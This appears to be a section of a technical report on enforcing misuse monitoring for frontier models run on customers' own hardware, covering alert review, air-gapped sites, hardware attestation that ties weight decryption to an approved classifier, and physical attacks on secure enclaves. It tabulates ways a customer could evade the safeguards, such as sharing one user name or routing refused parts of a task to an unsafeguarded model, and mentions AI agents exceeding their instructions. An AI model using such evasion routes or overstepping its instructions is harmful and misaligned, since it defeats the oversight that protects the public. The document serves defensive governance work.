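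A dishonest customer could also try to turn off the monitoring by deleting the stored data or withdrawing the key. On a hosted service, the developer can then refuse to run the model. Anthropic already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations without the required retention setting. When the customer runs the machines, only sealed software could enforce such a rule, and the developer would need proof that the software was still running.

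### Who reads the alerts

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns that regulated firms using EFS will have to staff the alert queue themselves.

How well a customer can monitor for misuse depends partly on its size. Suppose a monitoring system flags one innocent user in 1,000 each month and has an 80% monthly chance of flagging a misuser. A bank with 20,000 users, one of them a misuser, would get about 20 false alarms and an average of 0.8 correct alerts a month, so about one alert in 26 would be correct. At an hour each, the reviews would take about 21 hours a month, which a bank can staff. The greater risk is that the analyst stops reading alerts carefully after fifty false alarms.

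A law firm with 200 users would have the opposite problem. It would get about one false alarm every five months, and the person who handled the last one might have left. Whoever reviewed the alarms would also have little idea what an AI-assisted attack looks like.

A developer could help by supplying written examples of real cases and someone to call. The customer could repeat its pre-delivery alarm test once or twice a year and time the response. For small customers, an outside security company that already monitors their networks might be a better reviewer than an employee who reviews only occasionally.

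### AWS AI Factories

Neither company's announcement mentions AWS AI Factories or air-gapped sites. Pogorelec's list of platforms that support EFS does not include AI Factories, but it was published a week before Claude launched on that service. It is therefore unclear whether either system works there, and an assessor should assume that neither does until AWS or the developer confirms otherwise in writing.

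EFS would be easier to adapt than most kinds of monitoring. An AI Factory runs Bedrock software, and AWS already operates the safeguards on Bedrock. AWS also supplies storage inside the factory, so the conversations could stay in the building. The analysis is automatic, so no AWS employee has to read anything, which seems compatible with Zero Operator Access. EFS would also let Anthropic apply its 30-day rule to Fable on site without asking a bank to send its prompts elsewhere.

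AWS and the customer would still have to decide where to store the safety data. Storing it in an AWS Region would send the customer's prompts out of the building, while keeping it inside would mean using some of the factory's computing power for the analysis, which somebody would have to pay for. The factory's link to its parent Region could carry new classifiers in and a brief signal out. The customer would have to agree to the signal, and the parties would have to decide whether it went to AWS, Anthropic or both.

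### Air-gapped sites

An air-gapped site has no such link, so the developer would have to deliver the whole monitoring system with the model. The customer's staff could still receive alerts immediately over the site's internal network, but updating the system and telling anyone outside about an alert would be much slower.

#### Stale classifiers

An air-gapped site has to wait for the next delivery of updated classifiers, and then for its security staff to inspect and install the files. If inspection and installation take 20 days, and a new misuse technique is discovered on a random day, the site will wait on average half the delivery interval plus 20 days for classifiers updated to detect it.

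The site can partly make up for the delay by running each new classifier over old traffic. This would reveal an attack after the fact, but only if the site still had the conversations, so it has to store them for at least as long as the longest wait. The last column assumes a ministry with a million requests a day, averaging 5,000 tokens each, or about 20 gigabytes of text a day.

| Delivery interval | Average wait | Longest wait | Storage for the longest wait |
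|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35 days | 50 days | 1 terabyte |
| 90 days | 65 days | 110 days | 2.2 terabytes |
| 180 days | 110 days | 200 days | 4 terabytes |

Even four terabytes of traffic fits on a single modern disk, so storage costs don't justify deleting it after 30 days. Privacy may be a better reason, because a larger store of sensitive conversations is more attractive to a spy. A new version of the model may also need new monitoring. For example, a probe that reads a model's internal activity has to match that model, so the developer should ship the two together.

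#### Hardware

The monitoring system competes with the model for chips. Suppose that it uses a small model that costs a twentieth as much per token as the main one. The same ministry handles 5 billion tokens a day, and the extra computing power depends heavily on how the monitor reads them:

| Method | Tokens the monitor reads each day | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Read each request once | 5 billion | 5% |
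| Read the full 30-day window again every day | 150 billion | 150% |
| Read each request once, write a 100-token summary, and read 30 days of summaries every day | 8 billion | 8% |

The last figure excludes the small amount of computing power needed to write the summaries. The second method is not feasible for most customers because the monitor would need more computing power than the model. The third is practical but can miss an attack if the summaries omit the detail that connects the requests, such as the name of a server. A sensible compromise is for the monitor to read every user's summaries, then read the full conversations of the few users who look suspicious.

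Small sites face a further difficulty because they cannot easily buy 8% of a chip. Giving the monitor one GPU on an eight-GPU appliance would use an eighth of the capacity. The site could instead analyse each day's traffic overnight, when few people use the model, but an attack that began in the morning might go unnoticed until the next day.

#### Alerts that leave by hand

Anything the developer learns from an air-gapped site has to leave on paper or a disk, after the customer's security staff have checked it. OpenAI's signal would suit this well because an alert, with eight categories and four levels of severity, has only 32 possible values, or five bits of information. The staff can read it in a second and see that it contains no secrets.

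The simplest way to get these alerts out is to include them in the request that renews the model's licence. The customer has to send that request anyway, and the sealed software could be designed to include the alert totals in every request. With a renewal every 30 days, the developer would learn of an alert an average of 15 days after it was raised, plus the courier's travel time. The developer could use the alerts to decide whether to renew the licence or order an audit, but not to interrupt an attack.

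Some customers will object to disclosing even five bits. The fact that a defence laboratory's model raised three biology alerts in a month might itself be classified. The developer could then agree to let an auditor with security clearance review the alerts on site and report only whether the customer handled them properly.

To stop an attack at once, the monitoring software could suspend any user who triggers a severe alert until two people from different departments have reviewed it. Suspensions would sometimes lock out an innocent analyst in the middle of urgent work, so the site would need reviewers on duty whenever the model was in use. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on infrastructure for privacy-preserving safeguards, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such safeguards in the cloud. All three are harder when the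 site has no network connection to the developer and only people in the building can correct a mistake.

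## Using attestation to verify what the hardware runs

Whoever administers a machine can normally delete any program on it, including monitoring software. Attestation lets a developer check remotely whether this has happened. The hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and the developer releases the decryption key for the model's weights only if that software includes the monitoring.

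### How attestation works

The developer needs a way to tell a genuine chip from an imitation. Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacturing and never exposes it to software or to the machine around the chip, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Producing the chip's signature requires this key, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

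When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing its hash, which changes if even one byte of the software changes. A verifier, which may be the developer or a service it trusts, can then check the machine:

1. The verifier sends a random number, called a challenge or nonce.
2. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the random number.
3. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
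4. It checks that the random number is the one it has just sent. Otherwise the customer could record a good statement on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send the recording.
5. It compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.

The measurement is useful only when compared with a known value, so the developer has to build the approved software and record its measurement in advance. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* tells operators to register the measurement of the software image before anyone releases a key for production use.

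The software also needs protection after the check. It runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The TEE also disables the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to watch or alter a program, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.)

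An AI server has CPUs as well as GPUs, and the verifier should check both. Intel warns that checking the GPU alone is less secure, because the CPU controls the data that enters and leaves the GPU.

### Making the weights depend on the classifier

Suppose a developer installs a model at a bank that administers its own machines. Nvidia has published a blueprint for this arrangement, in which the weights arrive encrypted and the developer never sees the bank's prompts or outputs. The developer supplies the software image, a file holding everything the protected area will run, so it can include a misuse classifier and a log writer along with the model server. The process could then go as follows, based on the key-release steps in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic:

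1. The developer builds the image, with the classifier's settings inside it, and adds its measurement to the approved list.
2. It sends the image and the encrypted weights to the bank.
3. The bank starts the image in the protected area, and the hardware measures it.
4. The running image creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the public one to a key service, inside the signed statement.
5. The key service checks the statement. If the measurement is on the list, the service encrypts the key to the weights so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it.
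6. The image decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer prompts.

Suppose one of the bank's administrators removes the classifier because it keeps blocking a colleague's work. The image is a file on the bank's own disk, so the administrator can edit it, but the edited image has a different measurement. When the machine restarts, the key service finds no match and sends no key, so the bank cannot decrypt the model's weights until it restores the classifier. The administrator cannot fake the old measurement, because the hardware computes it.

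Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested a related system by changing a line of the safeguard's code. Verification caught the change in all ten trials. This shows that the team built the check correctly, though a determined customer would try other things:

| What the customer tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Loosening the classifier's settings | No key if the settings are part of the measured image; otherwise nobody notices |
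| Stopping the classifier after the machine has started | Ordinary administrator's tools cannot reach it, so the customer needs a flaw in the software |
| Copying the encrypted weights to another machine | No key, unless that machine also runs the approved image |
| Cutting the log writer off from its storage | The model keeps answering without a log, unless the developer designed it to stop |
| Sending everyone's prompts under one user name | Nothing; the log has the right words and the wrong person |

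The last row describes a serious weakness for cross-request monitoring. In Nvidia's blueprint, the customer decides who may send prompts, and the prompts usually pass through a gateway the customer runs. A sealed log writer can record only the user name the gateway supplies. The developer could move the login system into the measured image, but many customers would resist this because they already have a company-wide login system.

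Even so, attestation addresses unlogged use, which log audits could not. If the model cannot run without the approved log writer, the customer will find it much harder to keep a session out of the log or run a second copy without logging. The developer can also use probes without trusting the customer's administrators to leave them in place.

### Who keeps the key and who checks the code

The bank should not control the approved list, because it could add its own version of the image. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design does not protect against a compromised administrator of the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar danger when the service runs in a cloud account, where an intruder with administrator rights could access the weights with "a simple policy edit". When a vendor operates the hardware, as AWS does in an AI Factory, an assessor should ask who can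 change the list and whether the developer sees every change.

An air-gapped machine cannot contact a key service outside the building, so one solution is to run the service on site, inside its own protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this is hard to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage. A service that held its keys only in memory would lose them in a power cut, and the customer would have to wait for the developer to supply them again.

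Attestation usually happens once, when the machine starts, so it does not slow down individual requests. But if a machine has run for six months, the developer's evidence about it is six months old. In that time, the developer may have found a flaw in the classifier version it runs and taken that version off the approved list. The machine should therefore repeat attestation regularly, for example whenever it renews an expiring key.

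The bank also has reason to be cautious, because the developer's image will read its clients' data. Nvidia says its design does not address the danger of a malicious image from the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone involved be able to inspect the source code, and that the build be reproducible. The bank can then build the image itself from the code and check that the measurement of its image matches that of the developer's.

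This openness could let a misuser study the classifier and practise evading it. A sensible compromise is to publish the classifier's code but encrypt its weights, and to include the weights' hash in the measured settings. The bank could then confirm that the classifier cannot send prompts out of the building, without learning exactly what it flags.

### Two promises that use the same technology

Companies sell confidential computing with two promises. They promise the customer that whoever operates the machines cannot read the customer's data, and they promise the developer that the customer cannot read the weights or remove the rules. Only the second promise helps with misuse oversight, but most products advertise the first.

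| Product | Promise to the customer | Promise to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in AWS AI Factories | Nobody at AWS or Anthropic can read prompts or outputs | None in public, beyond Amazon's statement that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Prompts and retraining data stay protected | None in the launch publicity; the safety tools serve the customer's own policies |
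| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Nobody who runs the service can read prompts or responses | None; Cohere operates the service |
| Nvidia's blueprint | The customer controls inputs, outputs and logs | The customer cannot read the weights; the developer could add misuse rules to the image |

Amazon presents Zero Operator Access only as a protection for customers. Anthropic would instead need evidence that each factory is running the agreed classifier. Since AWS administers the machines, that evidence would mainly let Anthropic check on AWS. It would not have to weaken the promise to customers, because a measurement of the software contains none of their data.

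Nvidia says its chips protect "user prompts and fine-tuning data" when customers run Gemini on their own hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that customers also get audit logs and tools to detect harmful content and enforce policies. These would help a bank catch an employee misusing the model, but they give Google no assurance that the bank has switched them on.

Cohere's *Security Model* states the first promise most clearly. It names every company that could normally read a prompt, including Cohere itself, and sets the goal of preventing all of them from reading it.

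Nvidia's blueprint is the only one of the four that openly makes both promises. It says the developer keeps control of the encrypted model and its keys, while the customer controls approved inputs, outputs and "telemetry collection". The image can guarantee that a log entry gets written, but not that the entry is kept, because the customer owns the disk. A developer that wants a log kept for 90 days would therefore still have to negotiate that with the customer, as it would with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

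Anthropic considered the second promise in a 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, which lists delivering models to customers' premises "without sharing the model with the customer" as a use of confidential computing. The paper describes a general design, so it is not evidence that AI Factories work this way.

### What current hardware supports

| Technology | What it protects | Role in running a large model |
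|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) on an Intel processor | Protects the model server and classifier code, alongside protected GPUs |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The same, on an AMD processor | The same |
| Nvidia Confidential Computing | GPU memory, and the links to the processor and to other GPUs | Runs the model itself |
| AWS Nitro | Customers' virtual machines, from AWS's own staff; Nitro Enclaves add a sealed area with attestation | Nitro v7 extends the protection from staff to Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs |

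Nvidia says its protection has reached its third generation with the Rubin chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic said in 2025 that a third party had verified Nitro's restrictions on AWS's staff. That was before Nitro v7, so it does not show whether the newer protection for AI chips works as AWS describes.

Large models need several GPUs, which used to be an obstacle to attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology. Nvidia's Blackwell servers now protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the traffic between them. Eight B200 chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each and leave some 460 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. A model with two trillion weights would have to use fewer bits for each weight or run across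 two servers, and the published measurements do not cover two-server setups.

The protection costs some speed:

| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich, 2025 | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% |
| Confidential.ai, 2026, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Confidential.ai, 2026, standard software | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | 1–7.5% |

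The figures in the first row come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), which found that the performance loss shrank as the GPU handled more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains the large gap between the second and third rows. Every small job that the processor hands to the GPU goes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds, and generating a token can take well over a hundred such jobs. In a simulation with 181 jobs per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence and submitted it as one job, protection made the step only 4% longer.

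Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance with the protection on. Only two of the fourteen throughput results it published show a loss of 2% or less, but even the worst is tolerable. On an eight-GPU server, a 3% loss is equivalent to about a quarter of one GPU. A 35% loss would be equivalent to nearly three GPUs, and a customer who paid for eight would have a strong reason to switch the protection off. Tying the decryption key to attestation prevents this, since the weights would no longer decrypt. The developer should still tune the software before delivery or expect complaints.

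These tests all measure speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, say they assumed the security guarantee holds and did not test it.

### Research on attested safeguards

Jin and colleagues designed their system so that a company running an AI agent can prove to outside users that a safeguard checked each response, without revealing the agent's instructions. On a customer's premises, the customer would instead be proving to the developer that the safeguard checked each response.

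The system signs a fresh statement for every response. The statement covers the measurement of the safeguard and a hash of the prompt and response, so nobody can attach it to a different answer. Running inside an AWS Nitro Enclave made the safeguards and responses 25 to 38% slower, and each signature took about a tenth of a second. These delays are fine for one chatbot, but a ministry with a million requests a day would need about 27 hours of signing for each day's traffic if one enclave signed responses one at a time. A more practical design would chain the hashes of many responses together and sign the latest hash every minute.

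A proof can be valid even when the safeguard it covers works poorly. One safeguard that Jin and colleagues used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its alarms were false. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. They also point out that the measurement does not cover the agent, so a flaw in the approved software might let the agent bypass the safeguard. Their remedy is to let the agent's owner add only text instructions, not programs. A developer could apply the same rule to anything a customer adds to the image.

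Schnabl and colleagues used attestation to link a model to its safety tests. An auditor sends encrypted test questions to a protected machine, and the developer sends the model's encrypted weights. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed result with a hash of the weights. Neither side sees the other's secrets. Later, a user can check that the model answering a prompt has the same hash as the one that passed.

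This would be valuable for on-site models because a developer might test a filtered model and then, by mistake or to please a customer, deliver the full one. With an attested test, a regulator could confirm without receiving the weights that the bank is running the version that passed.

The prototype was far from ready for a large model. It ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on ordinary processors at under two tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an unprotected GPU, though protected GPUs would remove most of this difference. The team also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 51%. If compression changes ordinary answers that much, it may also change dangerous ones, so an auditor should insist on testing the exact version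 that the customer will run.

*KNOX* (2026) extends attestation to AI agents, which may take many actions for a single prompt. Before the agent starts, a planner turns the user's prompt and any applicable regulations into a policy that lists which tools the agent may use. The protected hardware signs the policy together with its inputs, so nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later. It then signs a record of each call to the model and each time the system stops the agent. This helps when an agent exceeds its instructions, because an investigator can compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. It seems much weaker against a malicious user, because the policy is based partly on that user's own prompt. A request to attack a network could produce a policy that allows the tools for attacking it, unless the regulations rule them out.

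Cryptographic proofs can also show which model produced an output, without requiring trust in a chipmaker. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says these proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandfold slowdown, a ten-second answer would take nearly three hours, so for now protected hardware is the only practical option for a model in daily use.

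### What a valid attestation leaves open

The developer can confirm through attestation that a particular classifier is running, but has to find out separately how well it works. With Llama Guard's 54% detection rate, a misuser who sent five unsafe prompts would have a 98% chance of triggering at least one alarm if the classifier's mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because a misuser who finds a wording that works will keep using it. The developer therefore still needs to test the classifier against people trying to evade it, and to send updates. Each update changes the measurement, so the developer has to approve the new version and, after a reasonable time, withdraw approval of the old one.

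Attestation also can't show what happens to a model's output after it leaves the protected area. A bank's model might list customers who are behind on their loans, and staff could use the list to offer them help or to harass them. The signed record would be the same either way. Business records and complaints are much better evidence of how the bank used the list.

The hardest gap to close is a customer's use of a second model. A customer can run an attested Claude in one rack and an open-weight model with no safeguards in the next. The key service's records would show the developer how many machines had received a key to Claude, but nothing about the other model. The customer could ask Claude for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and the open model for the parts that Claude refuses, and nothing in the attested log would look wrong. Banning other models would be unreasonable,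 since most large customers use several, so the developer has to look for signs of this division with cross-request monitoring and accept that it will miss some.

### When the customer holds the machine

Manufacturers designed these chips mainly for cloud data centres, where the expected attacker is remote. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that manufacturers do not promise to resist attackers with physical access. The manufacturers assume that the machine is in a trustworthy building. But when a developer uses attestation to enforce rules on a customer, the machine is in the customer's own building.

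Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers with physical access to machines defeated protections of this kind in 2025. AMD says in its security notice of 28 October 2025 that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, Intel says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

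In December 2025, AMD released updates as an extra precaution for another problem that requires physical access, even though it also considers that problem out of scope (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the affected processors). In a technical paper, Intel (2026) claims that its memory protection works against software attacks in every category, but only partly protects the secrecy of data against physical attacks. It claims partial protection against tampering with data in such attacks in the stronger of the memory protection's two modes, and none in the other.

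RAND's two highest security levels call for protected hardware that resists physical attack, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. Manufacturers acknowledge that their current products do not promise such resistance, which nearly disqualifies attestation for the most dangerous models. A developer whose model needs one of those levels should not rely on attestation to protect it in a building that a possible adversary controls.

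A failure might also go unnoticed. If someone defeats the protection, the machine may continue to produce statements that look valid, and the developer would go on renewing its keys. Better evidence about the machine's location and owner would help a little. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company signs a statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to it. A developer could then refuse keys to any machine that AWS, say, has not claimed as its own. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach observe that a machine could leave the data centre and keep its valid statement until the statement expires or the owner updates its records. A simpler difficulty on a customer's premises is that the bank's staff can have physical access to a machine that AWS owns.

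Attestation is a strong control against network intruders, most rogue employees, and AI agents that overstep their instructions, because they cannot physically reach the hardware. It is weakest against a dishonest customer with skilled engineers, and against the few employees who have keys to the server room.

A developer can make physical attacks riskier by adding tamper-evident seals and cameras, and by having someone from outside the customer's organisation inspect them. The inspections have to be frequent. If an inspector finds a broken seal after six months, the developer can stop renewing the licence, but by then the customer may have a readable copy of the weights.
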